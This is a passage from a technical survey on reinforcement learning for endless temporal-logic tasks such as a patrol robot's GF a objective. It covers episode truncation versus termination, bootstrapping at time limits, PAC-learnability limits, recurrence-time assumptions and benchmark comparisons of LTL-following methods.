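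An agent with a second objective can also gain by making its visits rare. Kazemi and colleagues give an example in which a robot must satisfy GF a but earns a separate reward of 1 for each step it stays elsewhere. If it stays away for k steps between visits, its average reward is k/(k + 2). This average rises with k, so no fixed k is best, and the robot reaches an average of 1 only if it keeps lengthening its absences.

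Their remedy is a penalty that switches on at each step with a small probability β and stays on until the next accepting visit. A small enough β gives a finite-memory policy that satisfies the formula with probability 1 and comes as close to the best average reward as the designer likes. In seven test cases, the learned policies satisfied their formulas with probability 1 and earned nearly optimal average reward.

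### Failures that one run cannot survive

Resetting the automaton doesn't move the robot. In a single unbroken run, a robot that rolls down a ramp it can't climb is unable to return to the top and try again.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The learner can find out which is which only by trying one, and it cannot undo the choice. No learning algorithm can guarantee a good result without further assumptions or help. Plaut and colleagues let the learner ask a mentor what to do in unfamiliar situations.

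*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) observes that the theory of MDPs typically assumes either that episodes reset or that every state is reachable from every other. Kazemi and colleagues drop the resets and assume reachability. For tasks such as GF a, they relax this assumption slightly to allow states that the robot will inevitably leave for good, like a loading bay it passes through once. Such environments are called weakly communicating. *On Convergence of Average-Reward Off-Policy Control Algorithms in Weakly Communicating MDPs* (2022) describes them as the most general class in which a learner can be sure of finding the best average reward from a single run.

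Resets also help when every mistake is reversible. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, trained four standard algorithms on five simulated robots without resets. They chose weakly communicating environments and left out a one-legged hopper because it can't stand up after a fall. On three of the five robots, no algorithm learned a reasonable policy in most of its runs.

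They then added resets at random times, with a probability between 0.0001 and 0.01 per step. For a swimming robot, the improvement over random behaviour became 370% to 1,384% larger for three of the algorithms. The resets kept the swimmer near its starting position, whereas without them its recorded joint angle drifted to values it had not reached before. Recording the angle within a single turn prevented this drift and brought similar gains without resets. A humanoid robot instead got stuck near the ground for long periods, although it could get up. These tasks used ordinary rewards instead of LTL formulas, but a patrol robot trained with neural networks could get stuck in the same ways.

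### Estimating the average

The average reward is itself a limit, and a finite run gives only an estimate of it.

In a finite environment, the learner can do better than extrapolate from the running average, because it can estimate what each action does. The amount of data it needs depends on the bias span H, which measures how much total reward the robot can lose by starting in a poor position. If the best patrol averages 0.1 and the robot may start 500 steps away from its route, H is about 50. *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Weakly Communicating and General Average Reward MDPs* (Zurek and Chen, 2024) shows that in a weakly communicating environment with SA state-action pairs, about SA·H/ε² samples are enough to get within ε of the best average. With 1,000 pairs, H = 50 and ε = 0.01, this is 500 million samples, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. The result also assumes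 that the learner can sample any state and action at will, which a robot in one unbroken run cannot do.

The learner does not know H either. *Finding good policies in average-reward Markov Decision Processes without prior knowledge* (2024) proves that no fixed number of samples is enough to calculate a tight upper bound on H in every environment. A tiny change in the rewards can change which policy is best, and H can then change a lot.

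## Whether the end of an episode is the end of the task

Most learners still train in episodes, so someone has to decide whether the end of an episode is also the end of the task. When a robot's patrol stops after 500 steps, for example, the task may be over, or the robot might have continued if the episode had been longer. This decision affects the reward the robot should get, the information it should observe, and the policy it learns.

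### Complete trace or prefix

LTLf treats the episode as a complete trace, with nothing after the last step. Amjad and colleagues reject this reading for monitoring because the program keeps running after the monitor stops. They keep the infinite-trace semantics and let a monitor stop early only at a definitive prefix, one for which the LTL₃ verdict is already true or false.

Reinforcement learning software makes a similar distinction between termination and truncation. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), which describes a standard library for training environments, defines termination as an ending that depends on the state, such as success or failure, and truncation as a cut-off by time. The last state has a value of 0 after termination because no more rewards follow, but it still has a value after truncation because the agent could have gone on collecting rewards.

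The choice of semantics determines which episodes end in termination and which in truncation. Under LTLf, every episode ends in termination. Under the infinite semantics, an episode terminates only if its prefix is definitive. GF a ∧ GF b has no definitive prefixes, so every patrol episode ends in truncation. If the robot must also keep out of the stairwell, entering it violates the specification whatever happens next, so the episode can rightly terminate there with a value of 0.

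Termination also implies an infinite ending. Towers and colleagues note that the usual formal model is an absorbing state with a reward of 0. This state works like the "end" symbol, so a robot whose episode terminates at the charger counts as never charging again. If the robot's last state repeated instead, every step would be an accepting visit and the two-discount return would be 1. An environment that terminates whenever the robot docks is therefore unsuitable for GF a until the designer removes that ending.

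### What the cut does to the return

Suppose a learner treats truncation as termination. Take the reward with two discount factors, γB = 0.99 and γ = 0.9999, and a robot that makes an accepting visit every ten steps, starting at step 0. Its full return is 0.92, as before. An episode of 100 steps contains only ten visits. Each earns 0.01, and each round multiplies all later rewards by q = 0.99 × 0.9999⁹, or about 0.989, so the return is

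0.01 · (1 + q + … + q⁹) = 0.01 · (1 − q¹⁰)/(1 − q) ≈ 0.095.

A policy that makes the same ten visits and then fails forever also gets 0.095, which is correct for that policy. The table also includes two behaviours from the discussion of surrogate rewards.

| Behaviour | Satisfaction probability | Full return | Return cut at 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits every 10 steps forever | 1 | 0.92 | 0.095 |
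| Makes the same first ten visits, then none | 0 | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| Visits at each of the first 50 steps, then never | 0 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Visits at every step with probability 0.5, otherwise never | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.32 |

The cut return is highest for a policy that is certain to fail, and the perfect patrol ties for last. The second discount factor was meant to stop the learner from preferring frequent visits over reliable ones, but the cut restores that preference. The patrol ranks higher in longer episodes, overtaking the third behaviour after about 510 steps and the fourth after about 710. But at any length, it ties with a policy that copies it up to the cut and then fails.

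### Adding the value of the last state

Bootstrapping gives the two robots different totals. In the example, rewards after step 100 have a weight of q¹⁰, or about 0.896. The patrol robot is back at the charger, where its future rewards are worth 0.92, so its total is 0.095 + 0.896 × 0.92, which is again about 0.92. The failing robot earns no more reward, so its total stays at 0.095.

Q-learning adds the value of the next state at every step and needs to leave it out only at terminations. Bozkurt and colleagues' algorithm never leaves it out, so the 100-step limit in their first grid task acts as a truncation. If the algorithm left the value out at the limit, even a robot in an accepting state at every step would collect only 0.63, although it satisfies its task with certainty.

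This works only if the estimate already reflects what happens after the episode ends. Suppose every estimate starts at 0 and, after each episode, the learner replaces the starting state's estimate with the episode's return plus the bootstrapped value. The patrol's estimate is 0.095 after one update, 0.61 after ten and 0.88 after thirty, because each update effectively adds another 100 steps to the episode. Estimates that start too high can be more harmful. If the learner initially values the dead end at 1, the failing policy scores 0.99, which is higher than the patrol's score.

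Some estimates never improve. Suppose the failing policy relies on a charger that breaks after ten charges, and every episode starts with a new charger and stops at step 100. The robot never acts with a broken charger, so nothing corrects its initial guess about that state. If the state doesn't record wear, the two episodes seem to end in the same place and receive the same value. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues proposed bootstrapping at time limits in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017), calling it partial-episode bootstrapping. They acknowledge that it needs reliable predictions and recommend varying the initial states, which here would mean starting some episodes with a worn charger.

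One can also rely less on the estimate by running past the limit. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) extends a limit of T steps to

T + ln(τ(1 − γ)/r_max) / ln γ,

where r_max is the largest possible reward and τ is the error the designer will accept in the return. For an error of 1% of the largest possible return, this adds 459 steps with γ = 0.99 but 46,050 with γ = 0.9999. The patrol robot needs only about 4,100 extra steps to get within 0.01 of its full return, because its visits discount the future as well. That is still 41 times the original episode.

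### The time-limit experiments

Pardo and colleagues used a small grid to show that the two readings can call for different policies. One corner is worth 50 and the opposite corner 20, every move costs 1, and episodes stop after three steps. They trained three Q-learning agents:

- An agent that saw the remaining time went to the closest goal if it could get there, and otherwise stayed where it was.
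- An agent that bootstrapped at the time limit always went for the 50.
- A standard agent, which treated the limit as termination and couldn't see the clock, always set off for the closest goal, even with too little time to reach it.

The first policy is optimal for three steps and the second for an unlimited run. The third is optimal for neither.

The next experiments used simulated robots and PPO, a common policy-gradient method. Agents controlling a one-legged hopper trained in episodes of 300 steps and were tested for up to a million. PPO with bootstrapping clearly outperformed standard PPO, and an agent trained on episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, or two hours.

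The Infinite Cube Pusher task is the closest to GF a. A ball pushes a cube to a target and earns a reward of 1, then the target moves and the task continues without end. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually long enough to reach one target. In tests of 1,000 steps, the agent that bootstrapped reached far more targets than the standard agent.

Bootstrapping also fixed a problem with stored experience. How often a robot reaches the time limit depends on its policy, so old records of time-outs become misleading when the policy changes. On a grid with a 200-step limit, Q-learning performed much worse as its store of experience grew. With bootstrapping at the limit, the size of the store made almost no difference.

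These results are convincing for ordinary rewards, but the bootstrapping tests on robots used γ = 0.99. Rewards more than a few hundred steps away then have little effect, so the estimates have to carry information across only a few episodes. With the discount factor and short episodes of Bozkurt and colleagues, information about a rare visit may have to cross a thousand episode lengths. They achieved this with values stored in a small table, and the hopper and cube pusher tests don't show whether a neural network could do the same.

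### Current practice

For years, much learning code did not distinguish episodes that ended because the task was over from episodes that were cut off. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* explains that Gym, the library Gymnasium replaced, returned the same "done" signal in both cases, and that most users treated them as identical. In July 2022, the developers checked the top four Google results for "DQN tutorial" (DQN is Q-learning with a neural network) and found that only one handled the difference correctly.

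Gym 0.26 and all versions of Gymnasium return two separate signals for the end of an episode. Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* tells users to leave out the next state's value only when "terminated" is true. The *Changelog* (2022) of Stable-Baselines3, a popular collection of learning algorithms, dates proper handling of time-outs to July 2021 for algorithms that reuse old experience and to January 2022 for those that learn only from new experience.

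Some libraries let the designer choose. The robot-learning framework Isaac Lab has a setting called "is_finite_horizon", according to its *Source code for isaaclab.envs.manager_based_rl_env_cfg*. It is off by default, so a time-out triggers bootstrapping. Turning it on makes the time limit the end of the task.

Recent research mostly takes the distinction for granted. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes bootstrapping at time limits, but not at true terminal states, as standard practice for algorithms that reuse experience. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the distinction the most consequential implementation detail.

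Even with correct signals, the update can still be wrong. Many training programs reset the environment automatically, and gxm's *Design Decisions*, the documentation of another environment library, warns that the observation returned after a truncation then belongs to the next episode. If a learner bootstraps from that observation, the robot that has just failed for good gets the value of a fresh start, 0.92. Its total is also 0.92, so it ties with the perfect patrol again, this time at the top. For a product MDP, the learner has to save both the last environment state and the last automaton state before the reset.

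Emergency stops and collisions can interrupt an episode, as time limits do. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), an expert could stop a robot in an emergency. When the program marked these stops as terminations, the policy learned to avoid them above all else and its success rate collapsed, even though the additional reward for fine-tuning was 0 throughout. The paper therefore treats them as truncations. *ReBound* (2026), on learning to drive fast without resets, similarly points out that if collisions are terminal, the learned value covers only the rewards up to the first collision.

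In a temporal-logic task, whether the end of an episode is a termination or a truncation depends on the formula. If a person has to lift the patrol robot out of a doorway, GF a can still be satisfied, so the episode should be truncated. If the specification also requires that the robot never block a doorway, the same event violates it and is a termination.

### Showing the agent the clock

Some time limits are part of the task. The Farama Foundation counts these as terminations, and the agent's observation then needs to include how much time is left. Otherwise the same position can be worth a lot early in the episode and nothing at the end, and the learner averages the two values.

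In an example from Pardo and colleagues, an agent can stay where it is for no reward, or jump once for a reward of 1 into a trap that gives a penalty of 1 at every later step. The best policy is to jump at the last step, which the agent can't learn unless it observes the remaining time. Adding the remaining time to the observations also improved PPO's performance and stability across their 19 simulated control tasks. A robot under an LTLf specification needs this information too, because its best action can depend on how much time remains.

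An agent that can see the time can learn the wrong behavior for an endless task. The hopper that could see the time learned to throw itself forward at the end of a 300-step episode to gain distance, which Pardo and colleagues call a "photo finish". It would have fallen over if the simulation had continued. Towers and colleagues make the same point about a race over a fixed number of laps. A car may cross the line on course for a crash if the finish is a termination, but if it is a truncation, the car drives as though the race will continue, which is somewhat slower but safer.

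The patrol robot could learn a similar trick. Suppose it can sprint to the checkpoint in 8 steps instead of 15, but sprinting drains its battery and leaves it too far from the charger to get back. With ten steps left in the episode, sprinting adds one accepting visit, and the flat battery doesn't lower the score. If there were no time limit and the robot had a good value estimate, it would walk, because a flat battery would prevent all later visits.

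It is also unclear what such a robot's clock should show once the robot is at work. If the clock restarts every 500 steps, the robot will strand itself near the end of the first 500. A designer could freeze the clock at 500, but during training the robot saw that reading only in its starting positions, so it has learned little about how to act on it elsewhere.

### Episode length and the accepting cycle

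Bootstrapping lets a robot learn a patrol longer than any single episode, provided the episodes cover overlapping parts of it. Suppose the charger and the checkpoint are 60 steps apart, and every episode starts at the charger and lasts 100 steps. The robot can reach the checkpoint at step 60 and use the remaining 40 steps to head back, which leaves it 20 steps short of the charger.

The robot has never acted from that spot on a return trip, so the estimate there keeps its initial value. If that value is 0, the robot has no incentive to return to the charger, and it learns to complete only one round. Episodes of 120 steps would fix this because the robot could return to the charger in the same product state in which every episode begins, and the value learned for the first round would then carry over to the second.

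Short episodes can still work if they start in varied places. In the first grid task of Bozkurt and colleagues, every episode started in a random state. In the cube pusher, one success per episode was enough to learn a policy that went on to the next target. But if episodes rarely contain even one accepting visit, bootstrapping has no reward to propagate. Very long episodes waste experience whenever the robot gets stuck early.

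### Resetting the automaton

The designer must also decide whether a reset returns the automaton, as well as the environment, to its initial state. Under the prefix reading, resetting both is the natural choice because each episode begins a new infinite trace. Resetting the automaton is essential if it has dead ends. Otherwise, a robot that has entered the stairwell, or jumped too early in an LDBA, would begin the next episode in a dead end.

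When episodes are short, resetting the automaton along with the environment gives the robot less practice at the later stages of the task, because it always starts by needing the charger. If the designer keeps the automaton state instead, a robot that was on its way to the checkpoint starts the next episode still needing the checkpoint. This is harmless for the plain patrol, but if the automaton has a dead-end state, one mistake would leave the robot stuck there in all later episodes. Starting each episode in a randomly chosen automaton state gives the same variety without that risk. Relabelling recorded steps gives much of that variety without collecting new experience.

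Whichever option the designer picks, the learner must not record the reset as a step the robot took. In the nursery task of Bozkurt and colleagues, the robot is reset to the charger after every 1,000 steps. If a learner stored that move as an ordinary step, staying beside the baby until the episode ended would look like a way to reach the charger. Partial-episode bootstrapping avoids this because it never links the last state of one episode to the first state of the next.

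### Choosing a reading

Which reading a task needs depends on whether anything the robot did after the last step could change whether it had done its job. If nothing could, the episode is a complete trace. This is the case for a robot that must deliver every parcel by the end of its shift. LTLf scores this task correctly, the end of the shift is a termination, and the robot's observations should include the time.

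If the robot's later behaviour could still change whether it satisfies the specification, the episode is a prefix of a longer run. The time limit is then a truncation, so the learner should bootstrap there, and the robot shouldn't see how much time is left in the episode. A real patrol robot will also stop one day, but nobody knows when or wants the robot to prepare for it, so it is still better to treat the task as endless.

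A task can have both kinds of limit. Suppose a drone flies two-hour missions but trains in half-hour episodes that start at different points in the mission. The two-hour limit is a termination and the half-hour limit is a truncation, so the drone's observation should include the time left in the mission, not the time left in the episode.

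## What finite experience can guarantee about an infinite property

Bootstrapping estimates what would have happened after the episode, but not how far off that estimate is. A designer may want a firmer guarantee, such as an episode that proves the formula true, or a learned policy whose probability of satisfying the formula is within a known margin of the best possible.

A formula can allow a guarantee about an episode without allowing one about a policy, or the reverse. No episode can prove GF a, because its LTL₃ verdict is always "unknown". But if the designer knew every transition probability in a finite environment, a program could calculate a policy's probability of satisfying GF a without running any episodes. One visit to the charger proves F a, but in an unknown environment no algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy for F a after a number of samples fixed in advance.

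### Probably approximately correct learning

The usual standard for guarantees about learned policies is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. The designer chooses an error ε and a failure probability δ. After N samples, the algorithm must, with probability at least 1 − δ, return a policy whose probability of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. N may depend on ε, δ, the formula and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities. Jothimurugan and colleagues point out that this restriction makes it possible to tell when to stop learning.

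PAC algorithms exist for discounted rewards because very rare events hardly affect a discounted return. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 at every step until the floor gives way, which happens with probability one in a million per step. With γ = 0.99, a learner that overlooks this danger overestimates the return by only about 0.01%, but it estimates the probability that the robot stays up forever as 1 when it is actually 0.

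*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable if and only if it is finitary. A formula is finitary if there is a number H such that the first H steps of any trace decide whether it holds. The formula a ∧ X a is finitary, with H = 2. So is the bounded formula G[0,n−k] F[0,k] a once the designer has fixed n and k. F a, G a, GF a and FG a are not finitary, so recurrence formulas such as GF a are only some of the formulas that cannot be PAC-learned.

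### Two buildings that look the same

The proof uses two environments that differ only in where a rare transition leads. In both, a robot starts in a lobby with two buttons, and its task is F a, eventually reaching the charger. In the first environment, each press of the left button has a small probability p of sending the robot to the charger permanently, and each press of the right button has the same probability of sending it to a cellar permanently. Otherwise the robot stays in the lobby. In the second environment, the buttons are swapped.

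Always pressing the correct button succeeds with probability 1. The argument that a learner can't reliably find that button goes as follows:

1. Whichever button the robot presses, it leaves the lobby with probability p. The button it pressed last determines where it goes, and that place is the charger in exactly one of the two buildings. Any policy's satisfaction probabilities in the two buildings therefore add up to 1, so for ε below 1/2 no policy is within ε of the best in both.
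2. If every press during training has done nothing, the learner has the same data in both buildings. In at least one of them, it then finds a good policy with probability at most 1/2.
3. The probability that N samples reveal nothing is at least (1 − p)^N. In that building, the learner therefore fails with probability at least (1 − p)^N / 2.

For this to be no more than δ, the learner needs

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

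The table gives this lower bound for δ = 0.1.

| p | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | at least 16 |
| 0.01 | at least 161 |
| 0.001 | at least 1,609 |
| 0.000001 | at least 1.6 million |

Every row has three states, two actions and the same ε and δ, so a PAC algorithm would need a single N that works for all of them. No such N exists, because p can always be smaller. If p is 10⁻⁸, a million presses have a 99% chance of doing nothing.

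Jothimurugan and colleagues stress that the impossibility holds for any formula for N, not just polynomials. Better exploration wouldn't help either, because Yang and colleagues' theorem also covers learners that can sample any state and action at will.

The same two buildings work for GF a. A robot that reaches the charger stays there and satisfies the formula, while one that falls into the cellar violates it. For other formulas, Yang and colleagues change what is true in each place. For G a, for example, they would make a true in the lobby and at the charger but false in the cellar, so the charger again leads to satisfaction and the cellar to violation. They proved that such a labelling exists for every formula that isn't finitary, although the lobby, charger and cellar may each have to become a chain or loop of several states.

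An existing algorithm for finite-horizon rewards can be adapted to finitary formulas, with a sample bound that has terms proportional to H³ and H⁴, where H is the horizon. A designer who replaces GF a with a bounded formula can therefore have a PAC guarantee, but the sample bound grows steeply with the horizon. Going from 500 to 5,000 steps multiplies it by between 1,000 and 10,000, ignoring logarithmic factors and any growth in the automaton.

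### The effect of p in experiments

In any one building, p is a fixed positive number, and a learner that keeps pressing both buttons will eventually tell them apart. Yang and colleagues measured how long this takes for 15 existing algorithms, which combined five reward schemes with three learning rules. The schemes included Bozkurt and colleagues', which uses two discount factors, and Hahn and colleagues', which ends episodes at random.

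One task was the two-button problem, with five values of p from 0.1 down to 0.001 and 21 training lengths from 10 to 100,000 samples. Training was repeated many times for each combination to measure the fraction of runs in which the learned policy came within 0.1 of the best satisfaction probability. With the two-discount reward and Q-learning, this fraction rose from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve as the number of samples increased. The learner needed more samples to reach 90% when p was smaller.

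Yang and colleagues describe this growth as exponential, but their lower bound grows only in proportion to 1/p, which is exponential in the number of decimal places of p but not in 1/p. The other algorithms gave similar results, as did a second task in which a robot had to cross a grid with sticky cells and traps.

The experiment confirms that the training time needed depends on a probability the learner doesn't know. Yang and colleagues chose learning rates and other settings that let all the algorithms converge within 100,000 steps, so the experiment doesn't show them failing. Both tasks used F, so the experiment didn't measure GF a directly.

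### No discounted reward works everywhere

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) proved in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that no translation of F a into a discounted reward preserves the best policy in every environment if the designer doesn't know the transition probabilities. So although discounted rewards are PAC-learnable, a designer without those probabilities can't rely on learning one in place of F a.

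Suppose the robot can take a direct path to the charger, which takes one step and strands it for good with probability 0.1. It can also wait at a door that opens with probability x at each step and leads straight to the charger. Waiting succeeds with certainty. If the robot gets a reward of 1 for reaching the charger, the direct path is worth 0.9γ and waiting is worth

γx / (1 − γ(1 − x)).

With γ = 0.99 and x = 0.01, waiting is worth just under 0.5, so the learner takes the risky path. Raising γ to 0.9999 increases the value of waiting to 0.99, which fixes this case. But if the door opens with probability 0.0001, waiting is again worth about 0.5. For any γ close to 1, waiting is worth about 0.5 when the door opens with probability 1 − γ.

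No reward can avoid the problem, even one that depends on the robot's entire history. The proof starts with an environment where the direct path never fails and the door never opens. Any correct reward must give the direct path a higher return there, by some margin. Because of discounting, everything after some step t contributes less than half that margin to the return.

Now suppose the direct path very occasionally fails, and the door does open, but so rarely that it almost always stays shut for the first t steps. The returns hardly change, so the reward still favours the direct path, even though only waiting is now certain to succeed.

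This is compatible with the convergence results for surrogate rewards, which show only that a high enough γ or ζ exists. Alur and colleagues point out that the required value depends on the transition probabilities.

They also proved that no step-by-step translation into discounted rewards can ensure that nearly optimal policies for the reward are nearly optimal for the formula, even if the translation changes the environment as the random ending does. The average-reward translation of Le and colleagues preserves the best policies, but it can't provide a PAC guarantee either.

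### Assuming a smallest probability

The two buildings are a problem because p can be arbitrarily small. The most direct remedy is to assume a lower bound, p_min, on every nonzero transition probability.

Suppose the robot has repeated an action n times and never left its patrol route. If the action could take it off the route, the probability of staying on it all n times would be at most (1 − p_min)ⁿ. With p_min = 0.01, 688 tries bring this bound below 0.001, so the learner can treat the route as closed. With p_min = 0.000001, that takes about 6.9 million tries. If p_min is unknown, no number of tries can guarantee such a bound.

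Guarantees for GF a are possible in finite environments because whether the robot can keep patrolling forever with probability 1 depends only on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) recall this standard fact in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*. Once the learner knows the possible transitions, it can work out where an endless patrol is possible and then only has to maximise the probability of getting there. It never needs to observe infinitely many visits.

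*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) describes several earlier algorithms that rely on such knowledge. In 2014, Brázdil and colleagues used p_min to learn reachability with a PAC guarantee and explained how to extend their method to LTL. That same year, Fu and Topcu instead assumed that the learner knows which transitions are possible.

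### Assuming a recurrence time

Perez and colleagues replace p_min with a measure of how soon a run shows its long-term behaviour. For a fixed policy, the ε-recurrence time T is the smallest number of steps within which, with probability at least 1 − ε, the robot enters a set of states where it will circulate forever and visits each state in that set twice. For an environment, T is the largest such time over all policies that always take the same action in the same state.

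A designer who knows T can score finite episodes for GF a soundly. The program runs a fixed policy for T steps and builds a graph of the transitions that occurred. It then finds the set of states the robot ended up circulating in, and counts the episode as a success if that set contains the charger. Unlike in LTLf, the robot's position at the last step doesn't matter. On average, at most a fraction ε of episodes get the wrong score. With ε = 0.05, 600 episodes are enough to estimate the policy's satisfaction probability to within 0.1 with 90% confidence.

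Perez and colleagues find a good policy with an algorithm called ω-PAC. It builds a model of the environment and treats every action it hasn't tried often enough as if it guaranteed success. The best policy in this optimistic model therefore either works well in the real environment or leads the robot to actions it needs to try. The algorithm runs that policy for T steps from the start, updates the model and repeats. It stops when, in every state the policy can reach within T steps, it has tried every action often enough.

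With probability at least 1 − δ, the final policy's satisfaction probability is within 6ε of the best. The number of samples needed is polynomial in T, 1/ε and the numbers of states and actions, but it can be very large even for a small task. In one patrol task, a robot had to visit two cells of a grid infinitely often and avoid a trap, which gave a product of 12 states with four actions and T = 19. Perez and colleagues chose ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1. With these values, their formula requires about 71 million samples of each action in each state, or up to 3.4 billion in total, to guarantee a policy within 0.3 of the best.

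The program took about 40 minutes, and every policy it returned was optimal. Perez and colleagues suggest that the required number of samples may be larger than necessary in practice.

If the designer knows p_min but not T, Perez and colleagues provide an upper bound:

T ≤ 2|S| · log(ε/2) / log(1 − p_min^|S|),

where |S| is the number of states. The robot in the grid fails to move with probability 0.2. Taking this as p_min gives a bound of about 22 billion steps, compared with the true value of 19. Knowing T itself is therefore far more useful than deriving it from p_min.

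Neither assumption contradicts the impossibility theorem. In the two buildings, T is about 3/p steps for ε = 0.05, or about 3,000 steps when p is 0.001. A designer who knows T already knows a limit on how rare the decisive transition can be.

### Guarantees in the limit

A learner that doesn't know p_min can guess a value and keep lowering it. Palasamudram and colleagues do this for reachability, where the task is to reach a target at least once. In stage k, their algorithm uses 1/2ᵏ as a lower bound on p_min and sets both the error tolerance and the allowed failure probability to 1/2ᵏ.

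Suppose the true p_min is 0.01 and the second-best policy is 0.05 worse than the best. From stage 7 on, the guess is at most 1/128, which is low enough for the PAC guarantee to hold. The allowed error is also smaller than 0.05, so a policy within that error must be optimal. The failure probabilities from stage 7 on add up to 1/64, so there is at least a 98% chance that every policy from then on is optimal. As in Le and colleagues' sequence of discounted problems, with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail, but the learner cannot determine whether the last failure has already occurred.

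If p_min were one in a million, the guarantee would start only at stage 20, and the early stages might look the same. Following the proof can also make the later stages too long to run. With ten states, two actions and random exploration 10% of the time, the proof's lower bound on the chance of seeing the rarest transition in one simulation is about 10⁻³⁴ at stage 7.

Palasamudram and colleagues therefore made practical adjustments when they tested the algorithm on nine standard benchmarks. The learned policies reached their final quality at a median of stage 2. On one benchmark, however, the algorithm found an optimal policy long before it could certify one, because its upper and lower bounds on the best probability only began to converge around stage 16. Some benchmarks were also easy. In Zeroconf, the best probability of reaching the target was reported as 0, so the choice of policy hardly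 mattered.

They say their guarantee is stronger than that of Le and colleagues, which they describe as showing only that the policies' values converge to the best value. This overstates the difference, because in a finite environment, if the values converge to the best value, an algorithm that chooses among finitely many policies must eventually choose only optimal ones. The more useful advance is that the threshold depends on properties of the environment, p_min and the gap between policies, instead of on a sequence of discount factors.

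*Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (Chang and Bansal, 2026) presents Quasar, an undiscounted Q-learning algorithm that doesn't build a model. It fixes the value of targets at 1 and of dead ends at 0, and starts all other estimates at 0. The estimates converge to the true probabilities with probability 1, and the learner doesn't need to know p_min or any other number about the environment. With 1,000 states and ten actions, Quasar stores about 10,000 values, while a full model could need 10 million.

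The assumption is that the robot must eventually reach a target or a dead end. A patrol robot can avoid both forever by repeating its rounds or waiting in the corridor. Chang and Bansal note that one can merge each region where the robot could stay forever into a single state, but finding those regions requires knowing which transitions are possible. Hahn and colleagues' random ending would turn GF a into a reachability task, but it brings back the unknown threshold for ζ, and the robot could still wait in the corridor forever. Both 2026 papers tested only reachability, so how well these methods would work on GF a is still unknown.

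### What a thousand clean rounds can support

Suppose a trained robot follows a fixed policy and completes 1,000 rounds of the same patrol route without ever leaving it. What the designer can claim depends on the assumptions:

| Assumption | Claim the 1,000 rounds support |
|---|---|
| None about how rare transitions can be | None about GF a. A route with a one-in-a-million chance per round of a fatal exit would pass this test 99.9% of the time, but its satisfaction probability is 0. |
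| Each round carries the same independent risk, and only the next 100 rounds matter | With 95% confidence, the robot completes them with probability at least 0.74. |
| p_min is 0.01 | If the route had an exit, the robot would have stayed on it this long with probability at most 0.00004. The designer can be confident that it will patrol forever. |
| p_min is 0.000001 | Almost none. The designer would need about 3 million clean rounds for 95% confidence. |
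| The learning algorithm converges in the limit | None about this policy, only that the algorithm will eventually produce optimal ones. |

The claim in the third row is the strongest, but it is only as reliable as the value used for p_min. The designer of a simulated grid can read that value from the program, but a robot's data from a real building can't establish it, because an exit may be too rare to have occurred yet.

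## Whether finite scores track the infinite property

To compare policies on endless tasks, researchers need a score they can compute from finite episodes. They usually count the accepting visits in each fixed-length episode and average the counts over many episodes. Jackermeier and Abate scored DeepLTL this way. *JAXOLOTL* (Jackermeier, Cloete and Abate, 2026) uses the same score in a benchmark of six methods for following LTL instructions.

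The stated aim in JAXOLOTL is to maximise the satisfaction probability. For finite tasks the test measures this fairly directly, because an episode scores 1 if it satisfies the formula and 0 if it doesn't. No finite episode can show that a recurrence task is satisfied, so the test counts visits instead. Jackermeier and colleagues trained each method ten times and ran 512 episodes per formula, which makes the average count quite precise, but it still measures how fast a policy completes rounds and whether it lasts until the episode ends, rather than the satisfaction probability.

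The table gives their averages for ZoneEnv, the environment with coloured regions. GCRL-LTL is the earlier subgoal method that DeepLTL was meant to improve on. StructLTL comes from *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, and SemLTL from *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions*.

| Method | Success on finite tasks | Rounds on recurrence tasks | Accepting visits on persistence tasks |
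|---|---|---|---|
| GenZ-LTL | 100% | 6.5 | 492 |
| GCRL-LTL | 93% | 5.7 | 30 |
| StructLTL | 95% | 3.7 | 573 |
| DeepLTL | 92% | 3.0 | 540 |
| SemLTL | 83% | 2.6 | 533 |

GCRL-LTL and DeepLTL succeed about equally often on finite tasks, but GCRL-LTL completes almost twice as many rounds and does far worse on persistence. Jackermeier and colleagues say that recurrence results follow the same general trends as finite ones. Their Warehouse environment, where a robot moves vases and crates between regions, is a clear exception. SemLTL succeeds on 83% of finite tasks there and DeepLTL on 80%, yet in 1,000 steps SemLTL averages 0.2 rounds and DeepLTL 2.6. Recurrence therefore needs to be tested separately, even when the finite success rate is good.

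### A reversed ranking

Jackermeier and Abate found in their own paper that DeepLTL beat GCRL-LTL on all six recurrence tasks, but in JAXOLOTL, GCRL-LTL won on all twenty recurrence formulas in LetterWorld and ZoneEnv.

The sets of formulas differ but overlap enough to compare. In each of the following three tests, the ZoneEnv robot had to keep visiting three colours and never enter the fourth.

| Test | DeepLTL | GCRL-LTL | GenZ-LTL |
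|---|---|---|---|
| Jackermeier and Abate | 1.7 | 1.3 | not tested |
| Guo and colleagues | 15.7 | 14.6 | 32.8 |
| Jackermeier and colleagues | 2.3 | 4.5 | 6.6 |

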